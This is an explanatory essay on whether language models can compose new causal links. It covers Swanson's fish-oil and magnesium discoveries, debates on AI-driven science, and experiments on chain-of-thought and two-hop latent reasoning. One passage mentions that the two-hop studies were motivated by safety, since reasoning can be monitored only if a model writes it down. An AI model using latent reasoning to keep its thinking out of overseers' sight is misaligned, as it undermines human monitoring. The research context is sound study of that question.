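# Can a language model find new causal links between fields of knowledge, or only recombine what it was trained on?

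## What would count as a new causal link

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece, after training on more research papers, textbooks, code, newspapers and forum posts than any person could read. A working scientist knows one or two fields well, while a model's training text covers nearly all of them, so it seems reasonable to expect that a model would sometimes connect a cause described in one field with a problem in another. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether models do this, and about whether any results are new or only rearrange reasoning that people had already written down.

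In the August 2023 podcast *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of the AI company Anthropic what a scientist should make of the fact that models had memorised "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge" and had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Others have quoted the question since. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and that this points to a medical cure. Amodei granted that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models knew enough, at least in biology, where discovery depends on knowing many things at once, but that their skill at combining that knowledge was "not quite high enough".

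The question came up again in February 2025 in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The blogger recalled quipping in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked for them, and said this was now less clear. According to Dwarkesh Patel, nobody had given a good answer.

In 1986, a man found a connection in medicine by reading the titles of journal articles. It is an example of what a good connection could look like if a language model made one.

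### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold sets off spasms in the small arteries of the fingers, which turn white and numb. Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, worked out a possible treatment. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later tool for finding connections between published findings, he searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells. He then looked for articles on those blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelet aggregation, the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot, is also high in Raynaud's patients, and that EPA, a fatty acid in fish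 oil, reduces it.

In a 1987 follow-up, Swanson brought together 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood and 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease. Read together, the articles imply that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but nobody had published that conclusion before Swanson. Hardly any paper cited work from both groups, so the references didn't reveal the connection.

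Swanson called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge", and the pattern behind them is usually labelled with the letters A, B and C. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the procedure. A researcher collects the titles of articles on a problem C, such as Raynaud's, and on a candidate A, such as fish oil, and lists the terms B that appear in both sets. If some articles connect A with B, others connect B with C, and none connects A with C, the researcher has a hypothesis for an expert to review.

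*MKEM*, another paper on mining the medical literature, describes the pattern in causal terms: A causes B, B causes C, and perhaps nothing has been published about A and C. Swanson's evidence did not fit this pattern exactly. The claim about fish oil was causal, since it described how eating the oil affects people's blood, but the reports on Raynaud's patients said only that viscous blood and the disease occur together. Viscous blood might cause the attacks, result from them, or share a cause with them, and Swanson's argument requires that it cause them. Patel's wording has the same gap, because the fact that two things both cause a symptom does not imply that either of them cures anything.

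Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College soon tested the idea in a double-blind trial, published in full as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, the placebo. The daily dose of fish oil contained 3.96 grams of EPA and 2.64 grams of DHA, both omega-3 fatty acids. At the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks, the investigators measured blood pressure and blood flow in the patients' fingers, in room air and in water baths from 40 °C down to 10 °C. They also timed how long the flow took to stop. All the patients took olive oil for the last five weeks.

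In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks (p = 0.04). The gain was largest in primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying illness. Eleven primary patients on fish oil had an attack in the first test, and five of them had none at the week-six or week-twelve visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil (p = 0.05). In the coldest bath, primary patients' finger pressure was 32 mm Hg higher on fish oil than on olive oil (p = 0.02). The investigators concluded that fish oil helps in primary but not secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as scleroderma.

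Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had printed his 1987 paper, claimed the trial's first short report as support for his idea. That claim was reasonable, within limits. The comparison of five in 11 with one in nine rests on twenty people, and its p-value is exactly at the customary threshold. The trial also measured finger pressures and attack times but not viscosity, so it tested the two ends of Swanson's chain without the middle. One of the investigators' reasons for trying fish oil was that omega-3 acids improve the way blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so fish oil may well help for a reason Swanson did not propose.

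### Magnesium and migraine

Patel returned to his question in April 2025, with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as guests, and this time he gave an example. He said someone had noticed that magnesium deficiency has an effect in the brain that resembles a migraine, had suggested magnesium supplements, and had cured a lot of migraines. He was describing Swanson, whose 1988 paper laid out eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. But the paper studied articles and included no patients, and Swanson was not the first to connect the two.

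Swanson (2011) reviewed the earlier reports, which he had cited at the time, in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*. A 1967 book on the pharmacology of magnesium contained six sentences claiming that an injection of magnesium glutamate had stopped migraine attacks. In 1973 H. Vosgerau reported the same result in ten patients, in a German-language article that was cited twice in the next fifteen years. As late as 1987, a search of Medline, the main index of medical journals, for titles containing both "migraine" and "magnesium" returned only that article.

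In the ten years after Swanson's paper came out, about 57 articles cited Vosgerau or one of two neglected papers from 1985, and all but two of them also cited Swanson. Swanson guessed that the report hadn't caught on in 1973 because nobody knew enough about how magnesium might act on migraine, and that eleven possible pathways supplied the missing explanation. If he was right, he made a real contribution, but it was to give people a reason to take seriously a treatment that was already in print.

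### Four kinds of novelty

Patel's question covers both causal links and causal chains. A *causal link* is a claim that changing one thing changes another, not just that the two occur together. A *causal chain* is a sequence of causal links in which the effect in each link is the cause in the next.

A *recalled link* is a link that some training text already states. Magnesium for migraine was a recalled link by 1973, because Vosgerau had already stated it. A *composed link* is a link from A to C that no text states, although texts do state the links from A to B and from B to C. Fish oil for Raynaud's was a composed link in 1986. It is now a recalled link, because nearly every article about Swanson retells it, so a model that suggests it today has not made a discovery.

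An *unstated link* is one that no text states and that does not follow from chaining stated links. The Albany trial found something close to one. Swanson had written about Raynaud patients in general and gave no reason to single out the primary form, so finding that distinction required measurement. *Method transfer* means applying a technique established in one field to a problem in another where nobody had used it. For example, researchers adapted CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, as a tool for editing genes.

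Any of these can be new to the model without being new to the literature. If a model's training text left out Vosgerau and everyone after him, the model could compose the magnesium link from its parts. That would be a real achievement, even though Vosgerau, a German doctor, had proposed the link in 1973. If the training text did include Vosgerau, and the model repeated his claim to a neurologist who had never heard of it, the answer would look brilliant, but the model would not have composed anything. Researchers call it *leakage* when the answer, or a decisive part of it, was in the training data or in material that somebody gave the model. Leakage is hard to rule out because a check for earlier statements is likely to miss a report with two citations in fifteen years.

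### Why a composed link is still a guess

Chaining two true causal claims can produce a false one. In a stock example from philosophy, the contraceptive pill makes pregnancy less likely, and pregnancy makes blood clots more likely. Chaining these claims leads to the conclusion that the pill protects against clots. But the hormones in the pill also promote clotting directly. For a woman who would not have become pregnant anyway, only this direct effect applies, so the pill raises her risk.

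If each effect is proportional to its cause and effects add up, the total effect of A on C is *ab* + *d*, where *a* is the effect of A on B, *b* is the effect of B on C, and *d* is the effect of A on C by other routes. Someone who reads one literature on A and B and another on B and C learns *a* and *b*, but may find nothing about *d* in either, and *d* can cancel or outweigh *ab*. A chain can also fail because one of its effects is too small. For example, fish oil might thin the blood too little to make a difference in the fingers.

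Proposing a link is therefore different from establishing it. Bekhuis states that independent experiments, such as clinical trials, are still necessary after the A-B-C procedure. Proposing a link is also much easier. Swanson counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in Medline's subject vocabulary, which makes over 300 million pairs. In a pilot search, he paired 47 diseases with 18 substances, nearly all of them picked at random, and looked for titles from 1965 to 1987 that contained both. He found none for 789 of the 846 pairs. It is therefore normal for nobody to have written about a pair, and that absence alone is not evidence of a link.

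Pairs that share some intermediate term are also plentiful, so a model that lists a thousand plausible pairs with fish oil somewhere among them has not done what Swanson did. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked the indirect connections of Raynaud's by the number of intermediates they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A subtler statistical score moved them down to 1,512th and 458th. The paper notes that the comparison is a bit unfair to Swanson, because he had not worked by ranking everything. Two literatures can share a word simply because all of medicine uses it. Arrowsmith, the software that Swanson later built with Neil Smalheiser, needed a hand-made list of several thousand words to ignore, and a human to judge what was left.

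### How a model comes by its knowledge

In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens of human writing, as Patel describes in Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*.

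Predicting text well takes more than grammar. In the interview with Patel, Amodei gave the examples of a sentence that begins "two plus two equals" and a story in which Mary leaves an item in a room, Chuck removes it while she is not looking, and the next words describe what Mary thinks. A model that gets these right has learned some arithmetic and something about what people believe. It learns facts in the same way. Learning that fish oil thins the blood improves its predictions on articles about fish oil, and learning that Raynaud's patients have viscous blood improves them on articles about Raynaud's. Before 1986 no document contained the conclusion that joins these two facts, so this stage of training would not have directly rewarded a model for drawing it. This is one of several proposed explanations for why models do not produce discoveries unprompted.

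*Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Somebody has to design the score, as Amodei pointed out, whereas next-token prediction can be scored against any existing text. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code in moments, but the Albany group took seventeen weeks to score a proposal about Raynaud's.

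Many newer models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The steps help because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own, so later steps can use results it has already written down. On a question about Raynaud's, the steps might go from the disease to viscous blood, and then to things that thin the blood. A model that answers straight away has to combine the facts inside the network, which is called *latent reasoning*.

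Where the model gets the facts also matters. Its weights store facts implicitly, spread across very many numbers, and a given fact comes out only if the preceding text triggers it. Text in the *prompt*, the material that a user or a search tool supplies along with the question, is available to the model word for word. If someone pastes in one abstract on fish oil and one on Raynaud's and asks what follows from them, a correct answer shows reading comprehension, but the person who picked those two abstracts out of Medline has already done most of Swanson's work. A harder test would be to ask a model trained only on text from before 1986 what might help people with Raynaud's, with nothing else in the prompt, because the facts about both viscosity and fish oil would have to come from the weights.

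### Filling gaps or finding things out

Thomas Wolf, co-founder and chief science officer of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, doubts that any of this leads to real discovery. His March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* responds to Amodei's prediction that AI would achieve a century of scientific progress in five to ten years. Wolf writes that he was a straight-A student who could guess exam questions in advance, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He argues that AI developers test their models on the kind of exam he used to be good at, with hard questions and known answers. In his view, science advances when someone asks a question that goes against what everyone has learned, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun.

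Wolf calls what models do instead "manifold filling". If we picture existing knowledge as points scattered over a surface, the model fills in the spaces between the points but never leaves the surface. He expected more of the same training to produce "yes-men on servers". He was still making the case that June, when Fortune (2025) reported his comparison with Go. Mastering the game's rules is impressive, he argued, but inventing such a game would be a greater feat.

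Wolf makes two claims in the essay. The first is that language models "haven't generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts", which a single verified composed link would refute. The second, more ambitious claim is that a breakthrough has to step outside the training text or contradict it. No composed link can do that, because it follows from statements already in the texts. Wolf was open about how strict this second standard was. He expected models to produce, before long, at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' own, and he said in advance that it would not count. Yet he did count CRISPR, where, by his account, people had known for decades what the mechanism does in bacteria before two scientists proposed using it for something else. By that standard, method transfer can qualify as a breakthrough, but Swanson's fish oil link probably cannot.

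The usual reply is that human discovery is mostly recombination too. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) said this about inventions, and another replied that whatever percentage is recombination, the rest is the difficult part and current AI cannot do it. A commenter on Andy Masley's blog gave the example of the producer J Dilla, who made new music by cutting up existing recordings. These are opinions, but Swanson's career offers some evidence for the usual reply. He called the scientific literature "a potential source of countless recombinant ideas" (quoted in Bekhuis), and one of his own recombinations later succeeded in a controlled trial.

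Alexander told Patel that people do not do this either. English speakers use "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" all their lives without noticing that they share an old root for luck, until they read about it in an etymological dictionary. Patel answered with the example of David Anthony's *The Horse, the Wheel and Language*. Languages across India and Europe share their words for wheel, cart and horse, and those technologies are only about 6,000 years old, so Anthony inferred that the languages must go back to a single group of people. Genetic evidence for such a group arrived about a decade later. Alexander did not dispute the example but attributed it to years of thought and a lucky moment, which is different from a search through everything Anthony had in memory.

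People do find links by combining facts from separate fields, though not often and not on demand. If recombination counts as discovery when Swanson or Anthony does it, it must also count when a program does, provided the link was not already in the training text and survives a test. Wolf is right that this would not make the program another Copernicus, but Patel was not asking for that.

Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that cannot have been in its training data, to see whether it starts to generate the right questions. In 2006, Bekhuis had proposed a similar test for text-mining software, which involved giving the program only literature published before a certain date and checking whether it recovers a relationship that researchers confirmed later. But Wolf conceded that developers train most models on nearly everything people have written, so one forgotten article in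 German is enough to spoil the result.

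## Small models trained on overlapping clusters of variables

An experimenter who writes all of a model's training text can make sure that it doesn't already state the link being tested. Nobody can invent a medical literature large enough to train a chatbot, so researchers have instead trained small models on text about tiny artificial worlds, in which numbered variables or single letters stand in for things like fish oil and blood.

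Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step-by-step?*, ran an experiment that several later ones build on. They wanted to know why writing out a chain of thought often improves a model's answers, even though it gives the model no new information about the world. They suggested that the reason is *local clustering* in texts, meaning that most documents deal with a few closely connected topics and these groups of topics overlap from one document to the next.

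The articles Swanson studied on fish oil and on Raynaud's formed two such clusters, which overlapped on blood viscosity. A model trained on them could learn each cluster well. To answer a question linking fish oil to Raynaud's, it would have to go through blood viscosity, and one way to do that is to write out the intermediate step.

### Going through the middle

Suppose three variables, A, B and C, are each either 0 or 1. A is 1 with probability 0.5. B is 1 with probability 0.9 when A is 1, and with probability 0.2 when A is 0. C is 1 with probability 0.8 when B is 1, and with probability 0.1 when B is 0. Someone has read thousands of records that list A and B, and thousands that list B and C, but none that lists A and C. How likely is C to be 1 when A is 1?

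The way to work it out is to consider both values of B, weight each by how likely it is given A, and add the results:

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A)

For A = 1 this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and for A = 0 it gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. Knowing A therefore helps a great deal in predicting C, although no record mentions both. Someone who did not think of using B to connect A and C could still count how often C is 1 overall. Because A is a fair coin, this base rate is 0.485, halfway between 0.73 and 0.24, and they would give that answer whatever A was.

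The calculation assumes that B *screens off* A from C, meaning that once B is known, A gives no further information about C. This cannot be confirmed from the records. Among the cases where B is 1, A is 1 in about 82% and C is 1 in 80%, but no record shows whether these are the same cases. Depending on how much they overlap, both here and among the cases where B is 0, the probability that C is 1 given A = 1 could be anywhere from 0.68 (least possible overlap) to 0.97 (most possible overlap).

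So 0.73 corresponds to a composed link. If the true value is different, something else connects A and C, such as the direct effect of the hormones in the contraceptive pill. That would be an unstated link, and no person or program could work out its size from these records, however many there were.

### One hundred variables and 25 missing pairs

Prystawski and Goodman scaled this up to worlds of 100 variables, each with a value of 0 or 1. Each world is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps set the probabilities of the second. They added 100 arrows between randomly chosen pairs, never allowing a loop, and drew most of the probabilities close to 0 or 1 so that a variable's influence would carry far along a path of arrows.

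They then looked for pairs of variables with no arrow between them where knowing one value still helps a lot in predicting the other. They randomly picked 25 of the 50 most informative pairs in each network as *held-out pairs*, meaning that the two variables in each pair never appear together in training. They generated 100 networks this way and kept the ten whose held-out pairs were the most informative.

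To write a training sample, the program picked one variable at random and took every variable within a certain number of arrows of it. It dropped each of these with 20% probability, and if both members of a held-out pair remained, it removed one of them. The first line of the sample named the variable that would come last. The program then printed the remaining variables in random order, each on a line such as "X42=1". It wrote a million samples for each network.

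For each network, the researchers trained a separate *transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Each transformer had about 33 million weights and was a smaller version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The weights started out random, so they contained nothing learned from other text. Training took about 20 hours.

The researchers tested the model on the held-out pairs in several ways. In *direct prediction*, the prompt gives the value of one variable and the name of the other, the target, and the researchers record the probability the model assigns to the target being 1. In *scaffolded generation*, they first find the smallest set of variables that screens off one variable in the pair from the other. They add the names of those variables to the prompt one at a time, and the model fills in each value before it reaches the target. In *free generation*,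 the model writes both the names and the values of the intermediate variables until it happens to write the target's name.

In the last two methods, the researchers repeat the process ten times and average the results. This approximates the sum over B without requiring the model to do any arithmetic. In the three-variable example, a well-trained model would write "B=1" in about nine of the ten runs and then give C a probability of 0.8. In the other runs, it would write "B=0" and give C a probability of 0.1. The average would be about 0.73.

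### When the steps helped

The score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. There were 1,000 questions, because each of the 250 held-out pairs yields four: two directions, with the known variable at 0 or 1. For comparison, always answering 0.485 in the three-variable example gives an error of 0.06. The first version of Prystawski and Goodman's paper reports these errors:

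| Method | Neighbours shown together | Wrong neighbours shown together | All variables shown together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.002 |
| Scaffolded generation | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.001 |
| Free generation | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| Irrelevant steps | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.002 |

When the training samples showed neighbouring variables together, writing out steps cut the error by more than two thirds. Free generation did as well as scaffolded generation, so nobody had to choose the steps for the model. A second way of sampling the cluster sizes gave similar results.

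The bottom row of the table tests whether extra text of any kind would have helped. The researchers had the model fill in as many intermediate variables as in scaffolded generation, but chose them at random from outside the set that screens off the two ends from each other. The error was almost the same as for direct prediction.

For the column of wrong neighbours, the program drew its clusters from the map of a different network. The samples were just as small and the same variables still often appeared together, but those variables were mostly not closely related. Models trained on these samples learned little besides base rates. Even on informative pairs that the researchers had not held out, the models' direct predictions had an error of 0.085 against the true probabilities, but only 0.009 against the base rates. Writing steps made almost no difference because the models had no reliable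 links to chain.

When every sample showed all 100 variables, direct prediction was nearly perfect. Free generation made predictions slightly worse because the model wrote long lists of mostly irrelevant variables, which added noise. In the clustered worlds, direct prediction was also good for pairs that had appeared together, with an error of 0.007. Written steps therefore helped only when the two end variables had never appeared together but the variables between them had.

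In the final version of the paper, 70% of the traces that correctly clustered models wrote contained a set of variables that screened off the two ends from each other, against 34% for wrongly clustered models. The first version reported 74% to 76% and 35% to 40%. Free generation matched scaffolded generation even though about a quarter of its traces were incomplete, so a trace that misses part of the connection can still be useful.

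Free and scaffolded generation did better than direct prediction only when averaged over more than three runs, and with one or two runs they did worse. The three-variable example also needs averaging. Even if the model has learned every probability perfectly, a single run returns either 0.8 or 0.1, and its mean squared error is 0.061, no better than always giving the base rate. Averaging ten runs reduces the error to 0.006. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once gets a single run, although a long chain of thought can consider several cases in turn.

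The most surprising result is that training on clustered samples took less data than training on complete ones, even when the complete samples included the held-out pairs. In the final version of the paper, the program removed one variable of each held-out pair from otherwise complete samples. For a further comparison, the researchers left both variables in, so that a model could memorise the answers. It needed about 650 million tokens of training to become as accurate as free generation became after about 200 million tokens of clustered samples. With more training, the model given complete samples could eventually become more accurate. It probably learned slowly at first partly because a list of 100 variables contains 4,950 pairs, most of them unrelated, while a small cluster contains mainly related pairs.

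Models with 4.5 million to 87 million weights performed about equally well. The only model that failed had 8,644 weights, which was too few to learn the network at all.

This is good evidence that a language model can compose a link that its training text does not contain. Patel complained that models had not made a single new connection, and the experiment rules out the explanation that next-token prediction makes such connections impossible. But the researchers made the task much easier than Swanson's. They selected pairs with strong connections, usually only a few arrows apart, and gave the model the two variables to connect, while Swanson had to find fish oil among thousands of substances. The experiment also had no unrelated held-out pairs, so it doesn't show how often such a model would report a connection where there is none.

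The samples were also far more repetitive than any scientific literature. Each variable was at the centre of about 10,000 samples, while Vosgerau's report on magnesium was a single article. Because the questions went from effects to causes as well as from causes to effects, the models learned to predict one variable from another, which is different from learning how changing one would affect the other.

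### Why a gap appears

Prystawski and Goodman also proved a theorem about a simpler world, a single chain of variables Y₁, Y₂, … Yₙ in which each depends only on the one before. The training text shows only adjacent pairs. The model *q* minimises

R(*q*) = H(*p*, *q*) + H(*u*, *q*)

The first term is the usual training score on the samples *p*. The second pulls every prediction towards *u*, the uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely. This second term represents a trained model's tendency to give all values similar probabilities where it has no data.

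For two adjacent variables, the best prediction is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. Variables further apart never appear together in the samples, so the best direct prediction is the uniform one, which is 0.5 for a variable with two values, however strong the real connection is. An estimate that goes through the variables in between is closer to the true probability, even though the adjacent predictions it uses are slightly too uniform. The difference between the errors of the direct and indirect estimates is the *reasoning gap*.

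Suppose that each probability the model learns in the three-variable example is 0.9 times the true probability plus 0.1 times the uniform probability of 0.5. The model then gives B a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.9 when A is 1. It gives C a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.8 when B is 1, and 0.14 instead of 0.1 when B is 0. Estimating the probability of C when A is 1 by going through B gives 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.68. The true probability is 0.73, and the direct prediction is 0.5.

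The proof assumes that each link is symmetrical. For variables with two values, this means that the probability of a 1 after a 1 and the probability of a 1 after a 0 add up to 1. The example does not quite meet this condition, and without it a direct guess of 0.5 could be right by luck. Under the theorem's assumptions, the signal also weakens with each link. If each link keeps nine tenths of the signal, ten links keep only about 35%, so even the estimate from correct chaining approaches 0.5 as the chain gets longer.

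The trained models did not behave exactly as the theorem predicts. Those trained on wrongly clustered variables fell back on base rates instead of 0.5, and the paper does not explain why. Those trained on correctly clustered variables did better than predicted when they used no reasoning steps, with an error of 0.036, where a model that knew only base rates would have scored around 0.10. The researchers suggest that if A often appears with B, and B with C, training may link A to C in the weights. Combining facts this way, without writing anything down, is called *implicit reasoning*. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) finds that the arrangement of the training samples affects whether GPT-2-like models do this with two facts.

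Real training text seems to have at least some of the structure that the theorem requires. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), which restates the theorem to choose better worked solutions for training, compared reasoning text with a model's training data. Single steps had a similarity of 0.935 to the training data, out of a maximum of 1, and whole solutions had a similarity of 0.760. Part of that difference may arise because longer texts have more ways to differ. Still, the pattern is consistent with training data that contains most of the individual steps but not the full arguments.

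*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives an arithmetic example of such an argument. The training examples are products of single digits, multiplications by ten, and additions, with no problems like 7 × 26. A model can still answer 7 × 26 by writing out steps of the kinds it was trained on: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The theory takes the rule for splitting up the problem as given. Children learn that rule at school, but before Swanson nobody had a rule for getting from Raynaud's to fish oil.

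### Fragments of a longer chain

In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) split the problem into knowledge of the individual links and knowledge of which link comes next. Their worlds consist of letters with whole-number values. Each arrow between letters adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so B might always be A plus 1, and C might be B plus 2.

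The training text contained only fragments of the longest chains, each two to six letters long and interrupted by unrelated letters with random values. A typical line would be "A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1", with some filler text between the items. Many documents repeated the same sequence of letters several times with different values. The test was to write out whole chains of five, ten or fifteen letters. The prompt contained zero to four worked examples, each showing the whole chain with other values.

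Without a worked example, a model given a correct chain up to "B=" almost always wrote the correct number, even though it had never seen a chain that long. But when it had to write the letters itself, it almost never produced them all in the right order. A single worked example raised accuracy sharply. More examples helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

As Yin and Wang point out, no training document contained the complete order, so the models were following a sequence that was new to them. The learned links therefore worked outside the fragments they were learned from. But the prompt gave away the order of the chain, which is a form of leakage. A model told to go from fish oil to viscosity to Raynaud's only has to say whether the viscosity rises or falls.

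Prystawski and Goodman's models did find the intermediate steps on their own, probably because the two studies were designed differently. Their training samples listed only a variable's neighbours, so a neighbour was a natural thing to write next. Yin and Wang scattered random letters through every fragment, so a model that imitates the training text is likely to write a random letter after B. They also required every letter in the right order, while Prystawski and Goodman scored only the final probability and allowed detours. Scientific articles resemble both kinds of text, because they keep related things together but also contain many words unrelated to the causal chain.

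Accuracy also depended on the length of the fragments relative to the whole chain. Yin and Wang found a threshold at a ratio of about 0.3. Below that, the models mostly failed even with worked examples, and at 0.3 their accuracy approached 100%. For a chain of ten letters, this means fragments of at least three letters. Fragments of two letters can cover every link in the chain, so missing links do not explain the failures below the threshold. Yin and Wang argue that the models fail because, when the fragments are very short, a whole chain in the prompt is too unlike anything in training. They found the same pattern in full-sized versions of GPT-2.

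Accuracy also depended on the model's architecture. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains *attention heads*, which pick out earlier tokens and copy information from them to the current one. On chains of five letters, with fragments of up to three, a transformer with two layers and two heads in each wrote every chain correctly. Accuracy was 77% with two layers of one head each, 78% with one layer of two heads, and 2% with one layer of one head. Older networks without attention reached at most 2%, despite having about three times as many weights.

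Yin and Wang looked inside the models to see why two layers are necessary, and found two mechanisms. One is *induction heads*, pairs of attention heads in different layers that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose the worked example reads "A=100, B=101, C=103" and the new line begins "A=105,". The first layer stores information about B and the letter before it, A, at the comma after "B=101". At the comma after "A=105", the second layer finds that earlier comma, because both commas carry information about A, and retrieves B as the next letter to write. A single layer cannot do this, because the second step uses the result of the first.

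The other mechanism, *attention assignment*, supplies the value. Once the model has written "B=", it adds 1 to the value of A, without using the letters in between. To test this, Yin and Wang replaced one earlier value at a time with a random number and checked whether a simple linear formula could recover that number from the model's internal state at the equals sign. On whole test chains, the formula recovered the value of the parent letter (the one the arrow comes from) 74% to 82% of the time, and the values of other letters less than 5% of the time.

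They also proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out both operations almost perfectly on both fragments and whole chains. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce such a transformer, so the evidence from inside the trained models matters.

In full-sized language models, the order of the written steps may matter less. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) gave models scrambled versions of ready-made chains of thought. Models answered better with a fully shuffled chain of thought than with none, and keeping short runs of words intact recovered much of the benefit. Control experiments showed that the gain did not come mainly from copying the answer or from a general hint about the topic. The paper concludes that most of the gain comes from having the right words near each other, not from the overall progress of the argument.

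This agrees with Prystawski and Goodman's finding that the intermediate variables have to be relevant, but it makes it less certain that a large model follows a chain link by link. It also makes the choice of words more important. If most of the benefit comes from putting "viscosity" next to "Raynaud's", the hard part is coming up with "viscosity", which a ready-made chain of thought already supplies.

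### Chains, analogies and pretrained models

Chaining seems to be one of the easier ways to go beyond the training text. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), small models first learned individual facts about an artificial world, then learned to combine them, and only later learned to reason by analogy from one category to another. Analogical reasoning appeared once a model's internal representations of the two categories had taken on matching shapes. Whether this happened depended heavily on the data and training settings, and larger models were not consistently better at it. Method transfer looks more like analogy than chaining, because it requires seeing that problems in two fields have the same shape. Success at chaining is therefore weak evidence that a model could have seen that CRISPR could be used to edit genes.

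*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) is the most direct attempt to repeat the small-world experiments with ordinary language models, and its result was less encouraging. The researchers invented a causal world in which simple logical rules determine each variable. They took models already trained on human text and trained them further on written descriptions of events in that world. They then asked the models to make simple predictions, judge which variables go together, and predict the results of interventions, in which someone deliberately changes a variable.

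The models learned the individual mechanisms and handled situations that appeared only rarely in training. But they struggled to compose causal chains they had not seen, to deal with scenarios that had a new structure, and to apply what they had learned in one type of task to a related one. The paper concludes that current models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the world as a whole.

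According to Prystawski and Goodman's account, local information should have been enough, as long as the model wrote out the right steps. One difference is that their test questions looked just like the training samples, so a model only had to continue the kind of text it had trained on. The models in the 2026 study had to apply facts from descriptions of events to other kinds of question. Their trouble moving between related tasks suggests that this was part of the difficulty. A model trained on the literature on Raynaud's faces the same problem, because the articles report findings about blood and the question is what to give the patient.

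## Joining separately learned facts without writing the steps

Swanson first read about Raynaud's and later about fish oil. To find a connection like that before writing anything, a language model has to join the two facts inside its network.

Researchers study this kind of latent reasoning with *two-hop questions*. Suppose one training document states that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The model is asked where Russ's spouse was born and must answer with only the city's name. Each fact is a hop, and Hay, whom the question never names, is the *bridge*. The example has the same structure as a composed link, with Russ, Hay and Showing as A, B and C, although marriages and birthplaces are not causes.

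Questions about real people make poor tests because a model may answer them without joining the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" just because the actress and the country often appear together. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. This is hard to check across trillions of tokens, and other researchers have avoided the problem by making up the facts.

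### Invented couples and cities

Russ, Hay and Showing come from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), first posted as "The Two-Hop Curse". The researchers were interested in safety, because people can monitor a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down.

The researchers invented 693 trios of two spouses and a birthplace. For 450 trios, the training text contained both facts and, to teach the model the task, the two-hop question answered once with written steps and once without. For the other 243, the text contained only the two facts, in separate documents, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased each fact and each answered question 30 ways, which made 68,580 training items. They then *fine-tuned* four finished models on these items, which means training them a little further on a small, specialised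 set of texts. The models were Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, which are open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

All four models learned the single facts. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, though GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. But they scored no better than chance when they had to name the city straight away.

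A model could score zero and still assign the right city a slightly higher probability than a wrong one, so the researchers also checked the probabilities in the two open models. Throughout training, these models assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question. They had learned that Russ was married to Hay and that Hay came from Showing, but this did not make them any more likely to answer "Showing".

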